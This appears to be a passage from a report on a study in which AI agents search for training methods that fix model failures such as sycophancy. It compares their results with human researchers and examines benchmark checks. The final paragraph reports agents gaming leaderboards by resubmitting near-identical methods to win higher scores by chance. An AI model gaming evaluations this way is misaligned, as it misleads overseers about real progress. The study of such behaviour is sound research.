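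For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. This is better evidence than the leaderboard score, since nobody had used the hidden benchmark to choose that method. When the agents could optimise only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Scores on an instruction-following test, however, fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The methods still passed the check on general ability because it could reliably detect only drops of about 11 to 13 points.

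For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and their search first passed that idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge biases it upwards. And the agents made far more attempts, as there were only about four human ideas per failure. If human and agent proposals came from the same normal distribution of quality, the best of 150 would still beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations on average. The result supports using agents to make many attempts, but it doesn't show that a typical agent proposal is better than a human one.

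Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference between 30 runs that had one and 30 that did not. Sharing results may have helped. When agents working on sycophancy could no longer read the forum, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though each figure comes from a single run.

The agents tended to settle on one approach. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique. In two further runs, the researchers accepted only proposals that a judge considered novel. The winning methods scored at least as well as their conventional counterparts on the benchmarks, but in separate audits one did much better and the other did worse. Novelty alone is therefore an unreliable basis for rewarding proposals too.

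The researchers also found 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted essentially the same method to get a higher score by chance, and one of these attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard. A reward for beating the leaderboard's best score would directly encourage such resubmissions, unless the trainer rescored each apparent record before giving the reward.
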